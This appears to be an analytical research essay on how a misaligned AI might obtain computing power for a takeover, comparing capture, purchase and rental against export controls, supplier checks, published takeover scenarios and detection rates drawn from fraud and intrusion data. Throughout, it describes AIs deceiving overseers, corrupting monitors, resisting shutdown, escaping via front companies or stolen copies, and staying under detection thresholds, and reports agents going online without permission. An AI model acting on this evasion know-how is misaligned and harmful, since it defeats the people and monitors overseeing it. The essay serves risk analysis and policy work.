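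A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around US chip export controls by using the chips remotely in data centers abroad (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Overseas data centers now need a US license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Those already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* also mentions customers in Russia, Iran and Cuba.

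An H100 scores about 16,000 points on the scale that US export rules normally use, so the limit would be about 750 H100s, well above the 160 chips in Wijk's estimate. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, so an AI using a front company in another country would not need a license, however many chips it used. The rule may still hinder such an AI, because data centers must identify their customers to tell whether it applies.

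Suppliers may be a bigger obstacle than the government. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that before allocating chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds (companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out) for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia can take the chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. It has not published these requirements and declined to comment on them. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips have refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies.

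These checks would affect large tenants much more than small ones. A neocloud that needed 20,000 new GPUs for a single customer would have to tell Nvidia who the customer was. A customer that rented eight GPUs the neocloud had already installed would probably attract no attention from Nvidia, and Nvidia could not tell from a list of names that one of them was a front for an AI.

Another weakness of renting is that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, and its billing records show how much computing each customer uses. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* describes this as an advantage for regulators. A suspicious provider could act without waiting for the police, but its billing records show only that 160 chips are busy, not what is running on them.

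Identity checks have become stricter since 2024, mainly for large customers and Chinese ones. Small rentals may still be nearly as easy to get as Wijk found them.

### From 160 chips to 5 percent of the world's

The Decoder reports that Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and estimated that they needed over 10 gigawatts of power. The 160 chips in Wijk's estimate are about 0.001 percent of that total. Five percent would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 615,000 that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. They would need at least half a gigawatt.

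The table uses Epoch AI's newer total of about 20 million chips, so 5 percent is about a million. Except for Colossus 1, the power figures are based on OpenAI's ratio of 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and the rents are based on prices from Air and colleagues.

| Scale | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Power | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-terabyte model on 20 machines | 160 | 0.0008% | 0.17 MW | $0.3–0.5 million |
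| 100 groups of that size | 16,000 | 0.08% | 17 MW | $29–47 million |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 1.4% | 300 MW | About $850 million |
| 5 percent of the world's stock | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1,100 MW | $1.8–2.9 billion |

One group of 160 chips uses as much electricity as about 130 American homes. If the AI owned the chips, it could run them in an ordinary commercial building with a good power supply. It would not need a turbine and probably not a new grid connection.

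A hundred groups could each be in a different building, so they could avoid the power queues too. At this scale, the AI's problems would be paying up to $560 million a year in rent and avoiding detection. If each group had a 1 percent chance a month of prompting an investigation, the AI would face about one investigation a month.

The chip queue becomes a problem somewhere between 16,000 chips and the size of Colossus 1. It is hard to be more exact because cloud companies don't publish how many idle GPUs they have, but Anthropic's shortage in early 2026 suggests that hundreds of thousands of good chips weren't available to rent. An AI that wanted that many would have to outbid existing customers or wait for a provider to get new chips from Nvidia, which would want to know who they were for.

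Five percent of the world's stock, or a million chips, would be about a sixth of all the chips owned outside the five hyperscalers, which supports Wijk's concession. The AI could also rent from the hyperscalers' clouds, but it would then depend on the companies best able to notice it.

The world's stock of chips would also be growing while the AI built up its own. Suppose the AI started with 160 chips and earned enough to expand by 20 percent every month. It would have a million chips in about four years. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, a million chips would by then be only 0.06 percent of it, and the AI would need another four years to reach 5 percent. The stock may not keep tripling for that long, but the AI would still have to grow much faster than the industry for years without being stopped.

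Scattered chips are also less useful than the same number in one place. They can run many copies of an AI, but training a large successor on them would meet the same trouble SpaceX had linking Colossus 1 to its other sites. To improve itself by training, an AI would probably need a large campus, and those belong to companies that already hold chips and power.

### Might a small amount be enough?

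All of this assumes that an AI needs a lot of computing power, which falling costs give a reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, work that takes 160 chips today would take about 12 chips in a year and one chip in two years. Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of chips would probably fall more slowly.

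An AI outside the big companies could benefit from much of this progress through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute put them four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. By December 2026 the best one was about three months behind, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), although Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. At a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, a three-month lag means paying almost twice as much for the same ability, and a six-month lag means paying 3.6 times as much. Either handicap is small compared with having a thousandth as many chips as rivals.

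Companies that already hold computing power also benefit from this progress. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about 300 times the 16,000 in the table. If the same chips could do 13 times as much work a year later, Google would still be able to do about 300 times as much as the AI. In any contest, such as a race to develop better AI or a long struggle between an AI in hiding and the people searching for it, the AI's share of computing power matters more than its total.

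The share could also change without the AI gaining any chips. Another participant in the 2024 debate worried that if governments agreed to slow down AI development, companies would leave much of their capacity unused for AI research, while a rogue AI would ignore the agreement and might catch up. The critic who had dismissed the threat replied that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue AIs. The other participant accepted that this would reduce the danger but thought cutting off every rogue AI might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies.

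Share matters much less for a task that needs only a fixed amount of computing. Suppose that finding a way into a particular company's systems takes 10,000 chips for a month. Renting them would cost an AI at least $18 million. If the requirement fell 13-fold a year, the same task would take about 770 chips after one year and 59 after two, well within reach of an AI renting small amounts from ordinary cloud companies.

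The company would have those two years to strengthen its defenses. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders get the best models first and can use them during that time to find and repair weaknesses. The number of chips needed to break in might then fall more slowly than 13-fold a year, or even rise, but only if the company makes the repairs.

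An AI may need little computing power of its own to take over a company that already has a lot. It would not need 5 percent of the world's chips to deceive an executive or break into a scheduling system, and a few hundred rented chips might be enough to plan and carry out the attempt. Such an AI would gather its own computing power to prepare for the takeover, and it could gather little enough to avoid the queues altogether.

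## Which route do published takeover scenarios take?

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, published a post about AIs taking control of the data centers they run on. The discussion under it turned to whether a misaligned AI would seize computing power or buy it. Shlegeris expected the AI's first catastrophic act to be relatively easy and to take control away from people. He expected it to be zero-sum, with the AI gaining only what somebody else lost.

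Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, thought the AI might well trade for computing power with someone elsewhere in the world. He agreed that an AI would most likely become able to take resources without paying, but said this depended on many details of how events unfolded.

Shlegeris replied that it matters whose resources the AI trades away. If its creators have given it capital and it spends that on computing power elsewhere, it is still taking from them. If it sold a ten-trillion-dollar invention of its own and spent the proceeds on computing power, that would be closer to ordinary trade. Shlegeris expected the AI to spend its creators' capital first.

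Purchase is hard to separate from capture when an AI needs control over a company to pay for computing capacity. Suppose an AI that manages a company's cloud budget secretly signs a $5 billion lease for its own use. The landlord agrees to the deal and gets paid, so to the landlord it is an ordinary lease. But the company has lost $5 billion without knowing why.

A newcomer might raise its $50 billion by selling an invention like the one Shlegeris imagines. That sum is only half a percent of the imagined invention's price, but the AI would have to make the invention, find a buyer and collect the money. OpenAI already expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Even if chips were plentiful, an AI could spend money already in a company's account sooner than money it had yet to earn.

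Another comment in the discussion listed more ways to get computing power. The AI could persuade a stranger to buy some, convince a researcher that it deserved more of the existing data center, threaten someone able to supply it, or have a custom chip made. It would favor whichever plan people were least likely to detect. Shlegeris accepted all of these, except perhaps the custom chip, as examples of an AI taking someone else's resource and using it where people can't watch or interfere. The custom chip is also the only option that clearly requires waiting for a manufacturer.

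### Six scenarios

Several writers have since worked out in detail how a takeover might go. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, follows an AI named Clippy that escapes from a research experiment. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, describes how a large population of AIs could avoid being shut down. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) follows U3, an AI developed by a company called OpenEye.

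The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect is misaligned. Two of the other scenarios modify the *AI 2027* story. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) adds AIs that copy themselves across the internet from mid-2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two close American rivals.

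| Scenario | Where the AI's computing comes from | Who pays | Wait for new capacity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Rented cloud machines, then about a billion hijacked devices | Victims of theft, then the devices' owners | Only calls to raise account limits | People work out what is happening after about five days |
| Karnofsky | The developer's hardware, then a hidden "headquarters" | The developer, then human allies and the AIs' earnings | None given | Hard, because the headquarters looks like human property |
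| *2 Years* | OpenEye's machines, plus escaped copies outside | OpenEye, for the research | None for machines already running | Nobody notices the escape |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain's data centers, then AI-run industrial zones | The company, governments and investors | Computing grows at its normal pace in 2027; industry later doubles in under a year | Researchers find warning signs, but a committee votes to continue |
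| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Mostly rented cloud machines | People who launch the AIs, then the AIs' earnings | None for rented machines, though identity checks get in the way | Governments know but can't remove them all |
| Competing AIs | A Chinese developer, small clouds, then host governments | The hosts | Nearly a year to make chips for a treaty | The United States shuts the AI down but misses the theft of a copy |

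None of the six scenarios has the AI get its decisive advantage by ordering chips and turbines and waiting years for them. This only weakly supports the argument for capture, because the authors mostly don't compare how long the routes would take.

### Machines that somebody else has built

Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story, comes closest to buying its own computing power. It escapes onto a single outside computer, where it runs very slowly and can't tell whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years would give it the best odds if nobody has, but if somebody has, losing that computer would destroy it, so it acts quickly. It steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency on a Friday and spends Saturday buying all the cloud computing it can get. The only delay comes from spending limits on new cloud accounts, which it persuades sales representatives to raise.

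Clippy considers earning money honestly, by doing outsourced work or trading stocks, but rejects this as too slow. Shlegeris likewise pictured an AI going after existing wealth first and earning money later.

By Sunday Clippy is spending $50 million an hour. Air and colleagues put the cloud price of one H100 at $2.50 to $4 an hour, so $50 million would rent 12.5 to 20 million of them for an hour. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the story is set in an unspecified future year with better hardware, but the plan works only if cloud companies have an enormous amount of idle computing to sell over a weekend. They almost certainly did not have that much in early 2026, when Anthropic could not get enough computing for its own customers.

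At $50 million an hour, the stolen money lasts less than a day. Clippy next hijacks about a billion ordinary devices, whose owners pay for the hardware and electricity. These devices are poorly connected, so Clippy also takes over a billionaire's private supercomputer to use as its headquarters. The supercomputer can run only a few copies of Clippy at once, but its parts are so tightly linked that it is far faster on some problems.

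Within about two weeks, Clippy is also making hardware designed for its own needs. Gwern doesn't say how long the hardware takes to deliver, although a real chip plant takes three to five years to build.

Karnofsky starts from the hardware that trained the AI. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

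An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 15 million H100s working at full speed, or three quarters of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Karnofsky sets the example around 2036, when one company might well have that much computing power. But the AI would avoid the delay only because people had spent the intervening decade building data centers and waiting for turbines.

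Karnofsky argues that if people realized what the AIs were doing, they could attack or shut down the few places with most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want a headquarters that was safe from shutdown. They might hide it on their developer's servers while appearing to work for the company, which would be capture. Or human allies might rent servers and property for them, which would be leasing or independent accumulation, depending on the scale. Karnofsky doesn't say which approach would be faster and thinks the AIs could combine them.

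The headquarters grows as its AIs earn money, buy computing power and build factories. A headquarters disguised as a small trading firm might well escape notice, but if it wanted a gigawatt of its own, it would have to wait for turbines as other customers do.

### Leaving the company or staying inside

U3, the AI in *2 Years*, takes both routes. Some copies escape unnoticed through spies and an insecure cloud server, while the copy inside OpenEye keeps improving itself with the company's computing power. The escaped copies work closely with the one inside and rely on it for improvements, so they don't need enough hardware to do their own research. OpenEye pays for that research, and any chips it has on order will presumably serve U3 as well.

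In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download, and people send out copies with start-up money and instructions to multiply. About 70 percent of the resulting AIs focus on earning money, and they spend most of it on more computing power. There are about 100,000 of these AIs by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centers.

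Yet the AIs lack the computing power to improve themselves much. They can adjust existing models and write better software around them, but they can't make major advances. Wijk had conceded something similar in 2024 about AIs running outside the big companies.

Wijk estimates that 300 copies would need 160 H100s. At that ratio, a million copies would need about 530,000 H100s, nearly twice the computing power of Colossus 1, and renting them would cost roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a month. A smaller model would need fewer chips, but the population still grows tenfold in about five months, or nearly 60 percent a month. Growth that fast is hard to reconcile with a shortage of chips to rent.

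A million AIs make much less progress than the few hundred thousand that transform the whole field in *AI 2027* because they have less computing power for experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its AI and 25 percent for the experiments they design. Independent AIs doing research in the same proportions would need about five times as many chips in total as they use to run themselves. The copies of U3 outside OpenEye avoid this problem only because OpenEye pays for the experiments.

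In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, AIs rent computing power from cloud providers, and governments do more than the providers to stop them. One provider notices suspiciously heavy use from several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and realizes that an AI may be the customer. Reporting it would probably mean losing the AI to the authorities without compensation, so someone at the company copies the model and sells access to it. Governments later order strict identity checks, but many AIs get around them with help from people they pay, persuade, deceive or threaten.

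For comparison with the scenario's 100,000 AIs, the Hugging Face incident involved about 700 agents, which OpenAI itself had started.

Agent-4, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, sees no reason to leave OpenBrain. As long as it appears trustworthy, the company will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor. Staying also gives it far more computing power than it could rent.

Veld's version of Agent-4 prepares to leave because it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. It treats escaping alone as a last resort, since it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent, China's leading AI developer, then runs the copy on its own machines, so Agent-4 in effect gains the use of a second company's computing power without buying any chips.

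When both countries shut it down, Agent-4 retreats to small clouds and cryptocurrency-mining farms. It offers its services to governments, because they have most of the computing power it could still reach. More than a dozen start using it. But the United States has much more computing power than all of them, and its leading AI will soon pull far ahead of Agent-4, which has lost its place in a leading company. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, so they settle for a negotiated share of future resources.

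Veld's scenario is also the one where waiting for new chips matters most. The settlement requires new chips that will run only an AI enforcing the treaty, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, then gradually bring it back as monitoring equipment and the first new chips become available. The wait is plausible if factories can switch to the new design quickly, because at the current rate of growth, a year's production makes up two thirds of all the AI computing power in existence.

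### Capacity handed over willingly

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI neither steals nor buys its capacity. By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Stopping would sacrifice the American lead, because China is only about two months behind.

Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence that encourages trust and never sees evidence that would make it stop. The committee lets Agent-5 act with less and less supervision. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has complete control over OpenBrain's computing power. People still have to approve the most important decisions, but they almost always accept what it recommends.

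This still meets the definition of capture, because the committee doesn't know what Agent-5 wants and so can't give informed consent. But the people entitled to decide make the decision at every step, which removes most of the obstacles to using the resources a company already holds. Technicians keep the machines running, suppliers deliver on schedule, and the company's queue positions remain valid. The AI doesn't have to push very hard, because wide deployment is "what the humans wanted to do anyways", as the summary of *AI 2027* puts it.

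In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but it decides not to because people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently take seriously the objection that people could cut the AI's power, at least until the AI has made itself hard to do without.

The handover takes about eight months from the committee's vote, while a newcomer would take three to five years to build its own gigawatt. Agent-5 and its successor wait about two more years before turning on humanity. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AIs are "not in a rush" and want to be sure they can survive without people.

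Waiting this long makes sense only if suspicion fades. At a detection rate of 5 percent a month, the AIs would have about a 19 percent chance of lasting the 32 months from the vote to the takeover. They do much better in *AI 2027* because they have corrupted the system that monitors them and because people trust them more with every uneventful week. Clippy expects someone to find it at any moment, so it grabs whatever it can reach in a few days. In both scenarios, how the AI gets computing power depends heavily on assumptions about detection. METR's finding that stealth was among AI agents' weakest skills in early 2026 suggests that agents of that time could not have managed what Agent-5 does.

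A government could enlarge the handover by adding rival companies' data centers. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares a plan in August 2027 to take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. At the 38 gigawatts that *AI 2027* forecasts for all AI in 2026, the extra 30 percentage points would come to about 11 gigawatts, or 38 sites the size of Colossus 1. No manufacturer could deliver that much new equipment in months, but a government could order the transfer of data centers that are already running.

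The same power can work against a misaligned AI. In Veld's scenario, the president uses it to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival, Elaris Labs, whose AI looks more trustworthy. An AI that gains computing power because officials trust it can lose that computing power just as quickly if they come to trust another AI more.

Even a willing government can't produce new hardware immediately. *AI 2027* assumes that computing power keeps growing at its normal speed through 2027, even as AIs take over the research. When AIs make OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress becomes only about five times as fast, because half of it normally comes from adding computing power, which doesn't speed up. The scenario's forecast of 6 gigawatts for OpenBrain in 2026 also looks realistic, since OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected to reach the low double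 digits in 2027.

The scenario becomes much more speculative once the AI starts building things. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones would double their output in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy speeds this up. For comparison, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in under a year.

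AI computing power has recently been tripling each year, but the zones have to double everything in a year, including the turbine factories and chip plants that now take years to expand. A car factory can produce its own weight in cars because thousands of suppliers already make the parts, so its output is weak evidence of how soon new factories could supply everything a turbine or chip plant needs. If AI-run industry did grow that fast, today's queues would matter much less, and an AI with official permission to build might not need anyone else's place in them.

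If AI developed later than AI 2027 describes, people would have more computing power to hand over to it. When the scenario was published, 2027 seemed the most likely year, but it was not a firm prediction. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 15 months after the scenario's date of March 2027. If the world's computing power kept tripling every year, people would have about four times as much to hand over by then.

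### What a story can establish

A detailed story can show whether a chain of events holds together. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how the main parties might respond, and got comments from more than 100 people. Gaps are easier to find in a specific story than in a general claim that a clever AI would find computing power somewhere, because readers can check details such as Clippy's $50 million an hour against the number of chips in the world.

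Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the computing figures in *AI 2027* after writing it without changing much else, but that moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The plot therefore doesn't depend on exactly how much hardware OpenBrain has, and the scenario can't be used to estimate how much harder a takeover would be if chips and turbines were scarcer.

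Other kinds of scenario cover supply in more detail. CFG, a European think tank, points to Shell's energy scenarios, which model how supply-chain bottlenecks and limited resources can speed up or hold back a technology's adoption. CFG's *The future of AI* recommends testing whether a policy would work across several scenarios. For instance, a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would hinder Clippy and the AIs of the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, but not Agent-5, because it never rents anything.

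A story can't establish how likely its events are, and each detail that makes it more vivid also makes it less probable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the AIs in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If a story contained three independent details with a 20 percent chance each, all three would come true less than 1 percent of the time. The route the story takes can be more likely than the story itself, because many different stories could follow the same route.

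Leaving out every unlikely event would also be misleading. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, even though it would have about a 52 percent chance of happening at least once over two years.

Six scenarios avoid the equipment queue, but this is also weak evidence about which route is faster. Three of them share a fictional company and much of their plot, so they are far from independent. All six were written to describe how an AI might overpower humanity, or come close. Few people would write a story in which an AI orders a turbine with a five-year wait and is caught in the third year, even though that might be more realistic.

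## Which route yields more capacity, and by when?

An AI that takes over machines within months but soon loses them may get less computing in total than one that waits years for a site that nobody questions. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much capacity each route provides, how soon it arrives and how long the AI can keep it. Gigawatt-years can combine all three in one number.

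### A simple formula

Suppose a route provides a fixed amount of capacity after a delay, and the chance that someone finds and stops the AI is the same at every moment. The computing that the AI can expect by a given date is then:

**Expected gigawatt-years = G × (e^(−hd) − e^(−hT)) ÷ h**

- G is the capacity the route provides, in gigawatts.
- d is the delay before that capacity starts working, in years.
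- h is the detection rate per year, counted from the start of the attempt.
- T is the date of the comparison, in years from the start.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula applies when T is later than d, because the AI has no capacity before d. The term e^(−ht) is the chance that nobody has stopped the attempt after t years. Multiplying that chance by G gives the AI's expected capacity at time t, and adding this up from d to T gives the total.

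Because h is a rate, it can be higher than 1. When h is 1, defenders stop 63 percent of attempts within a year, and when it is 0.1 they stop about 10 percent. A 5 percent chance of detection each month corresponds to an h of about 0.62.

The table applies the formula to four routes. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Route | G | d | h | Chance of lasting until the capacity arrives | Expected gigawatt-years by year 3 | By year 10 |
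|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured running machines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Captured order due in two years | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| New purchase | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 61% | 0 | 2.39 |
| Small rentals | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 97% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

By year 3, the captured machines would have supplied 0.28 gigawatt-years, as much as Colossus 1 supplies in about 11 months. That total is half of 0.557, the difference between e^(−0.5) (0.607) and e^(−3) (0.050).

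Half a gigawatt is about 9 percent of the power Google's AI chips need, so capturing that much would be far more ambitious than a small rogue deployment. The five-year delay for a purchase is roughly the wait for a new GE Vernova turbine. The small rentals total 20 megawatts, slightly more than 100 scattered groups of 160 chips would use.

### When each route is ahead

Capturing machines that are already running is far ahead at year 3, but by then the AI has received 92 percent of all the computing it can ever expect from this route, because defenders have stopped 95 percent of such attempts.

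The purchase overtakes the captured machines after about five and a half years, six months after the new site opens. That figure accounts for the 39 percent of purchases that defenders stop before delivery. If the buyer got its turbines in three years, the purchase would overtake the captured machines after about 3.4 years.

This late advantage comes from the assumption that a purchase is ten times less likely to be discovered in any given year. If captured machines also had a detection rate of 0.1, they would yield 2.92 gigawatt-years by year 10, more than the purchase does, even though the purchase has twice the capacity. A purchase might be harder to detect, since the suppliers get paid and no company is missing its machines. But 0.1 is a guess, and it gives the AI an even chance of escaping discovery for about seven years. If the rate for a purchase were above about 0.4, the purchase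 would still have yielded less than the captured machines by year 10.

The captured order does badly because the AI has only a 14 percent chance of keeping control until delivery. With a detection rate of 0.1, the same order would yield 0.78 gigawatt-years by year 3 and 4.51 by year 10, more than any of the four routes in the table. A place in the queue is therefore a valuable target only for an AI that can stay hidden for years.

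Captured machines also lose their early lead if defenders detect them quickly enough. At a detection rate of about 3, they yield 0.04 gigawatt-years over three years, the same as the small rentals. The rentals match them with a twenty-fifth of the capacity because they start sooner and last longer.

A large lease could yield more than any of these over three years. If an AI working through a respected company rented 300 megawatts after three months, with the same detection rate as the small rentals, it could expect 0.52 gigawatt-years by year 3, nearly twice as much as from the captured machines. At the Colossus 1 price, the full 33 months would cost about $28 billion. The lease would still yield the most as long as its detection rate was below about 0.8.

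### Evidence from workplace fraud

No one has measured how long a misaligned AI could secretly use a company's computers, but there are data on people who secretly misuse their employers' resources. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition and unchanged since 2022.

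If the detection rate, h, is constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the median duration in years, because e^(−0.693) is one half. A median of one year therefore gives a rate of 0.69 per year. At that rate, captured machines would yield 0.42 gigawatt-years by year 3 and 0.51 by year 10, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 at a rate of 1.

The fraud data roughly fit a constant detection rate. At 0.69 a year, investigators would detect 29 percent of frauds within six months, and 3 percent would last more than five years. The actual figures were 33 and 5 percent, probably because some offenders are much more careful than others. Using the actual spread of durations instead of a constant rate lowers the yield at year 3 only slightly, from 0.42 to about 0.40.

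The offender's rank makes a bigger difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. The owners' and executives' frauds lasted longest even though they took more than three times as much per month as the employees' did. Their position presumably helped them avoid questions. If the same holds for AI, gaining control of a company's leaders would give an AI longer to use the machines than a rogue deployment would.

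Monitoring appears to shorten frauds. The median duration was 6 months for frauds detected through surveillance and 7 months for those detected by automated monitoring, compared with 24 months when the police alerted the victim. AI companies monitor their computers closely, so the shorter figures may be more relevant to them. A median of 6 months would reduce the yield at year 3 to 0.17.

### Evidence from computer intrusions

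Computer intruders are usually found much sooner than fraudsters. In the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, investigated for other organizations in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

If the median time to detection is 14 days, h is about 18, and the captured machines would yield about three millionths of a gigawatt-year, which is what two or three American homes use in a year. The AI needs six months to gain control, and its chance of remaining undetected halves every 14 days, or 13 times over that period, so only about one attempt in 8,400 would last long enough to get any computing power.

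| Evidence used for the detection rate | Median time undetected | h | Yield of captured machines by year 3 (gigawatt-years) | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by owners and executives | 23 months | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Fraud by managers | 14 months | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| All workplace fraud | 12 months | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Fraud by ordinary employees | 8 months | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
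| Espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 2.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All computer intrusions | 14 days | 18.1 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The yield at year 3 is more than 100,000 times larger at the overall median for fraud than at the one for intrusion. Most of that difference comes from the six-month delay. If an AI already working inside the company could start using half a gigawatt on the first day, it would get 0.63 gigawatt-years by year 3 at the fraud rate and 0.028 at the intrusion rate, a difference of about 23 times. At the intrusion rate, it would still get less than from small rentals.

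The overall intrusion figure probably understates how long an AI trying to stay hidden would go undetected, because it includes criminals who want the victim to know. Victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14 percent of Mandiant's cases and in 44 percent of its ransomware cases, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

Spies and North Korean IT workers are a closer comparison. The workers get hired under false identities, so like an AI inside a company, they have legitimate access and want to keep it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that both groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. If an AI went undetected for that long, captured machines would yield 0.09 gigawatt-years over three years, about twice as much as the small rentals.

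Some intruders last much longer. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that several North Korean workers went undetected for more than a year. According to Mandiant, intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. If the rate is constant, h is one divided by the average duration in years, or 0.93. This is close to the rate of 1 assumed for the captured machines, so that assumption describes an unusually stealthy intruder.

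### Why the figures don't transfer cleanly to AI

An AI capturing half a gigawatt would be taking far more than any of these fraudsters, and a company would find the loss much harder to overlook. At the Colossus 1 price, the capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a month to rent. That is about 150,000 times the $9,400 a month that the typical fraud in ACFE's survey cost its victim.

Tips led to 43 percent of the fraud discoveries, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An AI might work mostly with copies of itself, which would have less reason to report it. But customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips, and a hyperscaler has many of both.

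Intruders usually want information, which they can copy without taking it away from the owner. A 122-day espionage case may involve only occasional activity on a few devices, whereas an AI using half a gigawatt would keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy all day. In this respect the intrusion figures overstate how long an AI could stay hidden, although the overall median is too short in another.

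Both data sets also leave out undiscovered cases, because the fraud survey can't include a scheme that is still running and Mandiant investigates only after someone suspects an intrusion. The true median durations are therefore probably longer. Mandiant also notes that many organizations keep records for only 90 days, so investigators may be unable to trace how a longer intrusion began.

### How quickly do AI companies find and stop misbehavior?

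The few recent incidents involving AI are more relevant to the question. Three that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were discovered after about seven months, three months and 81 days. If the median is three months, h is about 2.8, and captured machines would yield 0.05 gigawatt-years by year 3, barely more than small rentals. But three incidents are far too few to establish a rate, and these were brief and involved no AI trying to hide anything.

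They do suggest that the rate may not be constant. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the second day, Anthropic had found three incidents in its cybersecurity tests that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Two affected organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

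In these cases the evidence was available all along, but people found it only when they had a reason to look. An AI's risk of being discovered might therefore stay low for months, then become very high after an incident at another company. Even then, a hurried search can miss something, as Anthropic's first one did.

The formula also assumes that people stop an AI as soon as they find it. The events before the Hugging Face incident show that stopping it can take weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, and agents were still breaking into systems on July 19, at least seven weeks after the first sighting.

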